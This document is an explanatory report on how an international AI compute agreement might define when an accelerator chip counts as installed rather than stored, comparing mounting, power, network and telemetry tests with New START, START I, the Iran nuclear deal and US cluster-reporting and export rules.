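# When an AI accelerator counts as installed: tests by server, power, network and telemetry

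## The question, the hardware and the four tests

An AI accelerator (here, a "chip"), such as the NVIDIA H100, is a processor built for AI calculations and sold with its own fast memory. Developers need thousands of these chips to train the most capable AI systems, so most proposals for international agreements on AI rely on controlling the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals, which contain many measures for tracking, locating and inspecting chips. Such an agreement could set a tight limit on the chips a country has in use and a looser one on the chips it keeps in storage. It would then need a rule for when a chip passes from storage into use.

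Suppose a finished rack of 72 accelerators stands in a data hall, connected to neither electricity nor a network. The owner can truthfully say that the rack has done no work there. An inspector can also truthfully say that it is complete and in position, and that a crew could get it running with cables, coolant and a switch. The 72 chips are installed if "installed" means fixed in a server, but not if it means drawing power, exchanging data over fast links or reporting to somebody outside.

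### Why separate installed chips from stored ones

A chip in a crate does no computing, but owners have ordinary reasons to hold some: spares for failed parts, deliveries in transit, and stock that arrived before the building was ready. A single limit on all chips would count a spare the same as a working chip, while a limit on working chips alone would let the owner stockpile any number of others.

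Stored chips matter because of breakout, in which a party quickly puts stored items into use and exceeds a limit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time as how long an actor would take to carry out a particular prohibited activity. If installed and stored chips have separate limits, a party that obeys both can install at most the sum of the two without acquiring more. How long that takes depends on the work needed to install the stored chips. With hypothetical limits of 100,000 installed and 50,000 stored chips, a party whose stored chips are already in finished racks of 72 would have to connect about 700 racks and find up to 99 megawatts to power them. If the stored chips are loose parts, the party would have to build the racks first.

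Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for the split. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited "ready-to-use" weapons (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). New START counts a missile launcher as deployed when it contains a missile, with a few exclusions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that does not draw this line. It treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction, which leaves owners no boundary to exploit. This fits the treaty's purpose, which is to stop dangerous training altogether and bring nearly all chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues still acknowledge the worry that existing chips make breakout time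 too short, since a country with neither the chips nor the factories that make them might need a decade or more to build what it needed. An agreement that lets chips exist has to accept some of that risk, and a separate limit on stored chips is one way to quantify it.

Whether a chip is installed or stored determines only which limit it counts against. Stored chips may need to be monitored as closely as installed ones.

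### From package to first workload

A chip leaves the factory as a package, with silicon and stacks of memory joined on a common base. The package cannot do anything useful alone because it has no power supply, program or route for data. A manufacturer mounts it on a circuit board, or in some designs on a smaller plug-in board called a module, and puts the board into a server, an enclosed unit that holds several accelerators and their supporting chips.

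Servers vary in size. The NVIDIA DGX B300 holds eight accelerators, and one version weighs 168 kilograms. In NVIDIA's rack-scale products, the server is a flat "compute tray" that slides into a cabinet. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the DGX GB200 system, each tray holds four accelerators, two general-purpose processors, network adapters and storage, and runs its own operating system.

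A rack is a cabinet of servers and switches. The one in the data hall could be a GB300 NVL72, which has 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and eight power shelves, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. Cables from a panel in the hall carry alternating current to the shelves, which convert it to direct current and pass it to a metal bar, the busbar, which powers the trays. A full rack needs up to 142 kilowatts. Each shelf can supply 33 kilowatts, so five of the eight can carry the whole load, and a rack can run while some of its shelves are not working.

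Racks this dense also need liquid cooling. Lenovo, which sells its own version, lists the parts: a coolant distribution unit, a manifold (the pipework at the back of the rack), quick-disconnect couplings, and cold plates that sit on the processors. None of the four tests includes cooling, though a rack with power but no coolant could not do sustained work.

Two kinds of network join separate servers into one machine. An interconnect domain is a set of accelerators joined by the fastest links available, which in the GB300 rack are NVIDIA's own NVLink. Each accelerator has 18 of these links, one to each of the 18 switch chips, over copper cabling built into the back of the rack, so all 72 accelerators can work as a single unit. The cluster network is slower and joins servers or racks to one another. The NVIDIA specification for the DGX GB300 lists 72 ports for this network, one per accelerator,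 and these are the empty sockets in the data hall. Each port carries 800 gigabits a second, or 100 gigabytes a second, in each direction, compared with about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink.

The third connection, a much simpler one, is the management network, which operators use to start machines and read their condition. Every tray contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer that monitors and controls the hardware independently of the main processors. A switch in the rack links these controllers to the management network. Telemetry, the automatic sending of such readings to a remote recipient, could travel over this network or the main one.

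The first workload comes last, but a chip may have computed a great deal before it reaches its owner. Server makers number the stages of assembly, with some variation between firms. Gigabyte's *Server Manufacturing Levels* gives the usual scheme:

- L10 is a complete server. Tests can include long "burn-in" runs and stress tests of the accelerators.
- L11 is a complete rack, with power, network and cooling fitted and checked.
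- L12 is a set of racks joined into a cluster, which the maker may test with the customer's own workloads.

After L12 the maker can ship the system to the data centre, where a crew connects it again. ASUS describes similar factory testing for NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, including the NVLink connections inside the rack. Any rule for counting chips therefore has to allow for chips that move backwards along the chain. The same chip may draw power and run a customer's program in a factory one month, be in a lorry without power the next, and then wait in an unpowered hall.

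### The four tests

Each candidate rule picks out one link in the chain. The last column applies it to the rack in the data hall.

| Test | A chip counts as installed when… | Main variant | The dark rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting | it sits fixed in a server, anywhere | the server must also stand in a data hall | Installed under both |
| Power | it draws power | a connection to a supply is enough | Stored under both |
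| Fabric | it has joined an interconnect domain | it must have joined the cluster network | Stored under both |
| Telemetry | it reports its own state continuously to an agreed recipient | one report is enough | Stored, unless it has reported before |

The variant of each test matters as much as the choice of test. If mounting counts anywhere, a chip becomes installed at the factory, at L10, while the server maker still owns it. If mounting counts only in a data hall, the owner can keep the same server in a warehouse indefinitely and the chip still counts as stored. Under the power test, a connected rack with its breakers off counts as installed if a connection is enough, but as stored if the rack must actually draw power.

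For the fabric test, an NVLink domain forms only when software registers the accelerators in it. That has not happened in the dark rack, whose switches have no power, although the copper links are in place and the domain looks finished. The cluster-network variant of the test would be easier to observe, since somebody has to run cables to the rack, but it would miss a rack that works alone. For telemetry, a single report fixes the date a chip counts as installed but leaves open how the chip could later be counted as in storage again. Continuous reporting solves that, but a missing report may mean that the chip is off, that a cable has failed or that the owner has blocked the signal.

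No agreement known to be in force in late November 2026 applies any of these tests to AI chips. Recent diplomacy between the United States and China has dealt with other matters. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), which sets up talks but no limits. In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of that agreement, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, includes no count of chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

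Two other measures from November deal more directly with hardware. A declaration under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains, commits its signatories to stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technology, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. The US Commerce Department now requires export licences for advanced chips in five more countries and restricts overseas data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. This national licensing rule depends on who obtains or uses the chips, not on whether they are mounted, powered or connected. Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement with limits, but wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not yet exist.

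### Four criteria for a good rule

Installed status should track usable computing power, so that when the installed count rises by a tenth, the computing power available to a party also rises by about a tenth. Because chips differ in performance, an agreement may prefer to count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, or about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The agreement would still need a rule for which chips to count. A rule that includes racks nobody can switch on, or omits racks in use, will give a misleading total in any unit.

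Another party must be able to check the status. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the available means: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors for quantities such as power, as well as whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect a determined state to get around the technical means until much more research is done. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is the draw of some 70 racks like the one in the data hall. Checking a single rack will usually take a person or a device on site. The other party must also know where the rack is, which is why proposals such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) include a register of each chip's owner and location.

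Nobody should be able to change a chip's status quickly and cheaply. Moving chips quickly from stored to installed is breakout. An owner over the limit can also cheat a count by making chips look stored on the day of the inspection and restoring them afterwards. Modern racks make some changes easy. Lenovo notes that technicians can service a tray in its GB300 rack without draining the coolant. Removing a tray deprives four chips of their power, their place in the interconnect domain and their means of reporting within minutes. The chips remain mounted in their server, because the tray is the server. This criterion is therefore in tension with the requirement that status track usable computing, since power draw follows a chip's activity closely but can change in seconds, while mounting changes slowly but reveals little about what the chip can do today.

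Finally, every chip must have exactly one status at any moment. A rule fails if it leaves a chip in a repair shop in neither group, or if two inspectors applying it to a half-powered rack can reach different totals. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have parties update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A register on that schedule can keep up with racks that arrive and leave, but not with a status that changes whenever an operator turns off a row of machines for the night, unless the rule also sets how long a chip must stay off before it counts as stored.

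## What arms treaties count as deployed or installed

New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had one limit for deployed weapons and another for a wider group that included empty launchers. Its negotiators therefore had to define when a weapon counted as deployed, and an agreement on chips would need a similar rule for when a chip counts as installed. The treaty expired in February 2026, but its definitions still show in detail how two rival states solved this problem.

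The definitions make up Part One of the Protocol, the technical document attached to the treaty. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a US government commentary written for the Senate, explains all 90 terms. The terms cover intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based and fly more than 5,500 kilometres; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); and heavy bombers. A launcher is the device that holds, prepares and fires a missile, such as a silo, a special vehicle or a tube in a submarine.

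| Item | Deployed when… | Non-deployed when… |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launcher | it holds an ICBM and is not a test launcher, a training launcher or at a space launch site | it is empty, or it falls under one of those exclusions, full or not |
| SLBM launcher | it holds an SLBM, its submarine has been launched, and it is not for testing or training | it is empty, or it is for testing or training |
| ICBM or SLBM | it sits in or on a deployed launcher | it is anywhere else |
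| Heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons | it is not a test aircraft and is not at a repair or production facility | it is a test aircraft, or it is at one of those facilities |

### What "contains" requires

A missile counts as deployed if it is in a launcher. The table doesn't list a target, a working guidance system or a crew on duty as requirements, so a missile in a silo counts even if it would fail when someone tried to fire it.

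The main text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, signed in 2010, goes further for missiles kept in stages by counting the first stage as the whole missile. This rule applied to every existing US type. Under a literal reading, a US silo holding only a first stage contained an ICBM, although nothing in that silo could have reached Russia.

The treaty addresses readiness separately, in Article VIII. A party whose activities might look ambiguous must take steps to reassure the other, which may include giving advance notice of "increased readiness". This notice does not change any count.

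Removing an ICBM from its silo for any reason, even maintenance, changes the count because both the missile and the silo become non-deployed.

Ford (2010), in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, complained that these definitions were partly circular, because a non-deployed launcher is one without a deployed missile and a deployed missile is one in a deployed launcher. This is true of those two definitions, but the definition of a deployed launcher avoids the circularity by requiring only that it contain an ICBM. Rules for chips could easily be circular too, for example if they defined an installed chip as one in an active server and an active server as one with installed chips. To avoid this, the rules must define at least one term by something an inspector can observe.

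### The three limits

Seven years after the treaty took effect, each party had to be within three limits:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, each counting as one.
- 1,550 warheads. For missiles, this meant the reentry vehicles (the parts that carry a weapon back through the atmosphere) actually fitted to deployed missiles. Each deployed bomber added one.
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together.

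In July 2009 the two presidents agreed on only two limits, one for delivery vehicles and one for warheads. The negotiators added the limit of 800 later. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that it was meant to restrict breakout by limiting the launchers and bombers that a party could hold in reserve and then deploy.

A party with 700 deployed systems could keep at most 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers. Filling the empty launchers and returning the rest to service would have raised its deployed force by a seventh. If an agreement on chips allowed 100,000 installed and applied the same ratio to the total, the owner could hold only about 14,000 more in storage. With the 50,000 in the earlier example, the owner could increase its installed chips by half.

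The treaty let each party own any number of non-deployed ICBMs and SLBMs, but only at certain kinds of site, including bases, storage and repair facilities, factories and test ranges. Moving a missile between sites could take no more than 30 days. Each missile had a unique identifier, and inspectors could visit the sites to check the declared numbers.

Ford thought this was a serious gap, because the warhead limit did not cover spare missiles either. He conceded that reloading a silo in wartime would be very hard. But earlier agreements had recognised that a crew might reload a mobile launcher in under four hours, and Russia was building mobile missiles while the United States had none. A cap on launchers limits how many missiles a country can fire at once more than it limits how many it can fire in a day.

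A cap on servers would restrain an owner with many loose chips only if servers were hard to get. An owner who can buy or build server boards quickly could soon install those chips, much as Ford's mobile launcher could fire the reloads lined up behind it. This is a reason for an agreement on chips to count stored chips as well, even though New START did not count stored missiles.

### START I counted missiles that were not there

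The 1991 START Treaty (START I) used a simpler rule. It counted almost every silo, and every missile tube on a submarine that had been launched, as a deployed launcher containing one missile, even if it was empty. An ICBM removed from its silo but kept at the same base still counted as being inside, unless another missile had replaced it (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, *START Treaty*, 1994).

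This is an attribution rule, which counts what the container is assumed to hold. START I counted warheads the same way, assigning a fixed number to each type of missile even if a particular missile carried fewer.

The results could be odd. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a US State Department fact sheet, lists several:

- After the United States retired its Peacekeeper missile, the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers.
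- The US Navy converted four Trident submarines to other uses, and their 96 former missile tubes could no longer hold an SLBM. All 96 still counted as deployed.
- Some SLBMs in storage bunkers counted as deployed while others beside them did not. The number of submarine tubes determined how many missiles had to count as deployed, so missiles in storage made up the difference.

The bureau presented these as faults that New START had corrected, at a time when the administration wanted the Senate to approve the new treaty. It said less about the advantages of attribution. A party gained nothing by removing missiles before an inspection, because the silo counted anyway, and the other party could check much of the total by counting silos in satellite images. But the count matched the actual force less closely as equipment fell out of use.

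An attribution rule for chips might count every rack position in a data hall as a full rack of 72 chips. Removing trays on the day of an inspection would then not lower the count. However, an owner who had built a hall and was still waiting for its chips would have a large installed count and no computing power, which fails the requirement that the count track usable computing. The rule would also encourage the owner to fill every position, since empty ones would count just as much against the limit.

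Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between START I and New START, each side used its own method to decide which of its warheads were deployed, so comparing their totals cannot show which side had more.

### Entering the count and changing status

New START distinguished between when a new item became subject to the treaty and when it became deployed. An ICBM or a mobile launcher became subject to the treaty when it first left its factory, and a silo when its door was first installed and closed. A submarine's launchers became subject to the treaty when the submarine was first launched, and a bomber when its airframe first left the building where it was assembled.

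A new silo with a closed door therefore counted towards the 800 while it was empty, but counted as deployed only once it held a missile. Each entry event was a one-time, external step that the other side had some chance of seeing. Russia and the United States also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left a factory, which helped the other side track it by satellite. An item stayed in the count until its owner converted or eliminated it by agreed procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

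Missiles routinely changed status. The United States expected to have up to two Trident submarines in long overhauls at any time, with their missiles removed. Those missiles no longer counted toward the limit of 700, but the empty tubes still counted toward the limit of 800. The owner had to report each change within five days, and the parties updated a shared database in which every missile had its own identifier. The 90-day chip registers in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be much slower.

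A party could get back under the 700 limit by removing missiles from launchers, but the empty launchers still counted towards the 800, so removing missiles did not let it build launchers beyond that total. Inspectors could compare the five-day notice with what they found at the base.

Bombers needed another method because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given a total of zero. As a compromise, the negotiators attributed one warhead to each deployed bomber. Crews could load weapons stored at or near the air bases, but bombers fly slowly and both sides regarded them as poor weapons for a surprise attack. The rule deliberately undercounted the weapons, since a bomber can carry more than one.

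The treaty counted a nuclear-equipped bomber as deployed unless it was a test aircraft or was at a repair or production facility. A bomber under maintenance at its own air base still counted, because a repair facility had to be a separate site that the party had declared for that purpose. The treaty also limited each side to ten test bombers, so a party could not reclassify much of its fleet as test aircraft.

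### What happened when the notices stopped

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but its system of checks had failed earlier. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. It also halted the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

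From then on the United States received no Russian notices of which launchers contained missiles. Satellites can be used to count silos but not to check whether a closed silo holds a missile, so the limit of 800, which covered both full and empty launchers, was easier to check from outside than the limit of 700. Losing the notices would have affected START I's attribution rule less. A rule that counts actual contents is more accurate while the parties cooperate, but it depends more on their cooperation.

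No replacement has followed. Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not accept and wanted a new treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that, the day after the expiry, the Kremlin said negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed on the need to start talks soon, and its spokesman dismissed the idea of an informal extension. Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

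Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no date for it and contains no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START is no longer in force, so its definitions now serve only as a model.

### The server as launcher

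The simplest way to apply New START to chips is to treat the server as the launcher and the chip as the missile. A chip would then count as installed when it is in a server. The treaty's three limits would become a limit on chips in servers, a limit on the combined capacity of those chips in H100-equivalents, and a limit on all servers, full or empty. Chips outside servers would have identifiers and declared locations but no cap, unless the parties added one.

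Under this translation, all 72 chips in the dark rack count as installed. The missing power and network cables don't matter, just as a missile's faulty guidance system wouldn't.

A server on a manufacturer's test bench would also count as installed. In similar cases, New START did not count test and training launchers as deployed, but it restricted where they could be located. Test launchers were allowed only at test ranges, and training launchers only at bases, training facilities and test ranges. An exclusion for factory testing of servers would need comparable restrictions: a declared building, a maximum number of servers and probably a time limit. Without them, an owner could run a large cluster for months and claim it was a burn-in test.

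### The four tests against the definition

The mounting test is the closest of the four to "contains". Both depend on how the equipment is physically arranged, not on whether it functions. That arrangement takes work to change, and an inspector can see it by opening the container.

New START also suggests a way to close the warehouse loophole in the data-hall variant of the mounting test. Apart from an exclusion for space launch sites, the treaty's definition of a deployed ICBM launcher did not depend on location. A separate article confined deployed launchers to ICBM bases, so a loaded launcher in a warehouse would have counted as deployed and violated the basing rule. An agreement on chips could likewise count every mounted chip as installed and separately list the buildings where installed chips are allowed.

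The power test has no counterpart in the missile rules, since a silo that loses electricity still contains its missile. The closest condition is that an SLBM launcher's submarine must have been launched, which happens once and can't be reversed overnight. A power rule based on that condition would depend on whether the hall had ever had electricity, regardless of how much power a rack was drawing on a given day. A version of the test that requires only a connection to a power supply is somewhat closer to New START, because the cable is physically in place, as a missile in a silo is.

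A count based on momentary states can miss equipment that is within easy reach. If the negotiators had counted the weapons on board bombers, both sides would have declared zero while keeping hundreds nearby. Similarly, under the strict power test, an owner can keep a hall's accelerators out of the count by switching the hall off for an inspection.

New START also has nothing like the fabric test. It counts missiles one by one, and a missile remains the same kind of weapon whether or not others are nearby. Chips are more useful when connected, because training a large model requires many of them to exchange data constantly. In an NVL72 rack the copper links are built in, so sliding a tray into place puts its four chips in position to join the interconnect domain. For such a rack, a fabric test that required only the physical links would give the same result as the mounting test. If the test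 required software to have registered the chips, their status would depend on a setting that an operator can change, and nothing in the missile rules supports that.

The telemetry test reverses the order that New START used. Under the treaty a missile became deployed when a crew loaded it, and the notice within five days recorded the change. If Russia had loaded a silo and told nobody, the missile would still have been deployed and Russia would have broken its duty to report. Under the telemetry test, a chip that stops reporting becomes stored, so an owner can lower its installed count by staying silent. After 2023 a rule of that kind would have put the Russian deployed force at zero. Reports are useful as evidence of a status that something else determines. (New START's exchange of missile telemetry concerned data from launches and had no effect on the counts.)

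### Where the comparison strains

Treating servers like missile silos has a serious weakness. Missiles and silos are separate objects that are joined late, so silos are often empty, and whether one is empty matters. Chips usually reach their owner already fixed to boards inside servers, and few servers are empty. If being in a server makes a chip installed, all of an owner's chips except some spare modules may count as installed, and a separate limit on stored chips would cover almost nothing.

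Two other patterns in New START fit better. Some missiles are kept in a launch canister, a sealed tube used to transport, store and fire them. The treaty presumed that every canister contained a missile once it left the factory where workers loaded it, but the missile counted as deployed only when it was in or on a deployed launcher. A finished server resembles the canister more than the silo, because it protects the chips and keeps them ready but still needs a place to run. The equivalent of the launcher would be a rack position in a data hall, with its electrical supply and coolant pipes. Some positions, and sometimes whole halls, are empty, so a limit on positions could serve the same purpose as the treaty's limit of 800.

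A bomber, by contrast, is a complete machine that counts as deployed by default, and it stops counting only when it is at a declared repair or production site. Under the same rule for servers, the owner would have to show that a machine is somewhere it cannot be used.

| Equipment | Server as launcher | Hall position as launcher | Server as bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose chip on a shelf | Stored | Stored | Stored |
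| Finished server at its factory | Installed, unless excluded as a test | Stored | Stored |
| Finished rack in a warehouse | Installed | Stored | Installed |
| Dark rack in a data hall | Installed | Installed | Installed |

All three readings count the dark rack as installed, but they disagree about the finished rack in the warehouse. The choice there depends on the purpose of the stored limit. If the parties want to let owners hold deliveries and reserves without using up the installed limit, it is better to treat the hall position as the launcher. If they worry more about a fast breakout, the bomber rule is safer, because moving a finished rack from a warehouse to a prepared position is much less work than assembling one.

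The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation stressed that New START had a one-to-one relationship between deployed missiles and deployed launchers. But a server holds four or eight chips, and some of its slots may be empty after a repair. Chips therefore have to be counted individually, with the server used only to determine whether they count as installed.

The scale is harder to deal with. New START tracked at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side, plus spare missiles, with inspection teams of up to ten people. A country with a million chips in racks of 72 would have about 13,900 racks, roughly 17 times New START's limit of 800. If owners moved 1% of those chips in or out of servers each month, reporting every change would mean more than 300 notices a day. A database can handle that, but a team of ten can check only a small sample. Counting racks instead of chips reduces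 the work but misses trays that somebody has removed.

New types of equipment could also escape an old definition. New START defined a mobile launcher as something mounted on a self-propelled device, and Ford suggested that missiles on trains might fall outside the limits because a railway car needs a locomotive to move it. The US government replied that the treaty's general definition of a launcher, based on what the device is for, covered trains as well. The general definition does seem broad enough, but the dispute arose because the treaty also contained a narrower one. Chip makers redesign their servers far more often than states redesign launchers, so a definition that mentioned trays or eight-chip boards could be out of date before the parties had ratified it. "Server" would therefore need to be defined by function too.

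### Centrifuges, cascades and monitored storage

Uranium centrifuges resemble AI chips more than missiles do, because they are useful only in large numbers and only when connected. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier ones. One machine separates very little, so operators pipe well over a hundred together into a cascade, where the gas becomes slightly more enriched at each stage.

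The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, had to describe Iranian enrichment plants at every stage of completion. Its quarterly reports gave separate figures for centrifuges installed, for the cascades they formed and for the cascades that operators were feeding with gas. In 2014, while an interim agreement froze further expansion, the figures were:

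| Plant and model | Centrifuges installed | Cascades | Cascades fed with gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, IR-1 (the basic model) | 15,420 | 90 | 54 |
| Natanz, IR-2m (a more powerful model) | 1,008 | 6 | 0 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | 2,710 | 16 | 4 |

Iran had about 19,100 centrifuges installed, but only 58 of its 112 cascades were receiving gas. The number of centrifuges in use therefore depended heavily on the definition, as the number of chips in use would for a country with many racks that were installed but not running. In February 2012, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported more than 6,000 empty centrifuge casings in position at Natanz but did not count them as installed centrifuges. These casings were equivalent to empty launchers, which have no counterpart that is easy to find among chips.

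The main limit in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was on installed centrifuges. For ten years Iran could have no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges installed at Natanz, in at most 30 cascades. It could keep another 1,044 at Fordow in six cascades, with no uranium there for 15 years. Two of those cascades were to spin without uranium and switch to producing other isotopes, and four were to stand idle. Iran had to move the remaining machines, about 13,000, into storage at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a failed one. In January 2016 the agency confirmed that Iran had completed these steps.

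Idle centrifuges still counted toward the number permitted under this deal. The four idle cascades at Fordow did, just as the dark rack counts toward the installed limit under the mounting test. A centrifuge counted as stored only after it was moved out of the hall to a place the agency monitored. Iran also had to remove much of the pipework and electrical equipment that had served the dismantled cascades at Natanz, so reinstalling the centrifuges would have meant rebuilding their connections. A similar rule for chips would require the owner to move the racks to a monitored store and strip the cables and power feeds from the empty positions.

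Events at Fordow support counting idle machines. The United States left the deal in 2018. In early November 2019 Iran announced that it would start feeding gas to centrifuges there, and the IAEA verified within days that enrichment had begun. The centrifuges had processed no uranium under the deal for almost four years, but they went into use in less than a week because they were already in place and connected. A test based on gas, the nearest equivalent of the power test, would have classed them as stored until that week.

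The deal addressed different concerns with separate rules. It limited the number of machines in position, banned uranium in some of them and required monitoring of the rest. For chips, this suggests that mounting or position could determine the installed count, while power and network connections could be separate conditions at particular sites. For example, a hall might be allowed to hold racks but not to connect them to a cluster.

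Centrifuges are still an easier case than chips. Iran's centrifuges had one owner, were mostly in two plants, numbered fewer than 20,000 and had little use beyond enriching uranium. Chips belong to many companies and do ordinary commercial work. Stopping a centrifuge can also damage it, whereas owners can switch chips off and on at far less risk.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring required by the nuclear deal, and the IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in the halls they were allowed to visit, but they no longer knew how many others existed. In October 2025 Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

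## How laws and draft agreements define AI chips and clusters

Laws and draft treaties already define AI chips, the computers that contain them and the clusters those computers form. The drafters had to decide how to treat hardware that is present but idle, although they did not write the definitions to separate chips in use from chips in storage. Under most of the texts, a chip that is switched off counts the same as one that is running.

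### US cluster reporting

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

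An H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it takes about 101,000 of them to reach the order's threshold of 10^20. But the order did not specify how many bits the numbers in each operation had to have, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. Counted in 8-bit operations, roughly 50,500 chips reach the threshold. The owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued either that they met the threshold or that they did not.

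In September 2024 the department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that kept the capacity threshold, raised the link speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre. Machines would belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joined them, even without a direct link between each pair. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and for large training runs, which the proposal also covered.

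Both versions apply the cluster-network variant of the fabric test, because they treat servers as a cluster only when fast links join them. Neither uses the power test. Both count theoretical maximum capacity, so a finished cluster would still count if its owner switched it off.

A hall with hundreds of racks like the dark rack is not yet a cluster, because it has no network cables, but the proposed rule also covered plans. Each quarter, companies would have had to report anything they intended to do in the next six months that amounted to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. An owner waiting for switches would therefore have had to report the hall, while an owner keeping the same racks in reserve, with no plan to connect them, would not. An agreement that limits stored chips could not use this rule, because it would miss the stockpiles that matter for breakout.

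The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, while the rule's list of reportable activities covered only acquiring one. A company with nothing new to report would confirm that each quarter and could stop after seven consecutive quarters. The notices would have shown when a cluster came into being, but there was no set procedure for recording when an owner shut it down or broke it up, which a count of installed chips also needs.

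The reports also would not have added up to a national total. A company with three separate clusters of 90,000 H100s each would own 270,000 chips but, on the 16-bit reading, would have no cluster to report.

Neither text is in use today. Under the order, the department sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

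### Export controls and the mounting test

US export controls come closer to the mounting test. In the Commerce Department's October 2023 version, entry 3A090 of the control list covers chips above a certain performance, and entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips. A boxed H100 falls under 3A090 and moves to 4A090 once it is in a server. Power and network connections make no difference, so the dark rack is a controlled computer in its data hall and would still be one in a warehouse or on a ship.

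The legal boundary comes slightly earlier than the one in the mounting test, since "electronic assemblies" seems wide enough to include a circuit board that has not yet been put in a server. An agreement would also have to settle how to classify such boards. Otherwise an owner could keep finished boards on a shelf, ready to be put in a waiting server within minutes, and dispute which limit they counted against.

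Customs officers and exporters have worked with this distinction for years, which is some evidence that mounting is a practical test to write into law. It is weaker evidence that the boundary would hold if people often disputed it. Exporters generally need a licence for both loose chips and chips mounted in servers, because a buyer could otherwise avoid a control on loose chips by ordering servers. They therefore gain little by arguing over which entry covers a chip. Owners would have a strong reason to argue if installed chips had a tighter limit than stored ones.

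The export entries also use a measure that avoids the confusion over 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × b, where M is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second and b is the length of the numbers in bits. The formula includes the 2 because each step counts as two operations. An H100 does about 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, M roughly doubles and b halves, so the result hardly changes. The 2023 rules control any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H100's.

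### How large a cluster has to be

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, uses the same formula. Its central term, "covered chip cluster", means a group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Owners must keep every such cluster in a declared facility that is open to inspection.

Sixteen H100s, each performing 989 trillion operations a second, together perform 15,824 trillion and have a combined TPP of 253,184. The definitions also give 15,824 as the TPP of one chip, but the two figures match only because the number of bits and the number of chips are both 16. *Article II*, an earlier version of the definitions, rounded the H100's speed up to 990 trillion, which gives totals of 15,840 trillion and 253,440.

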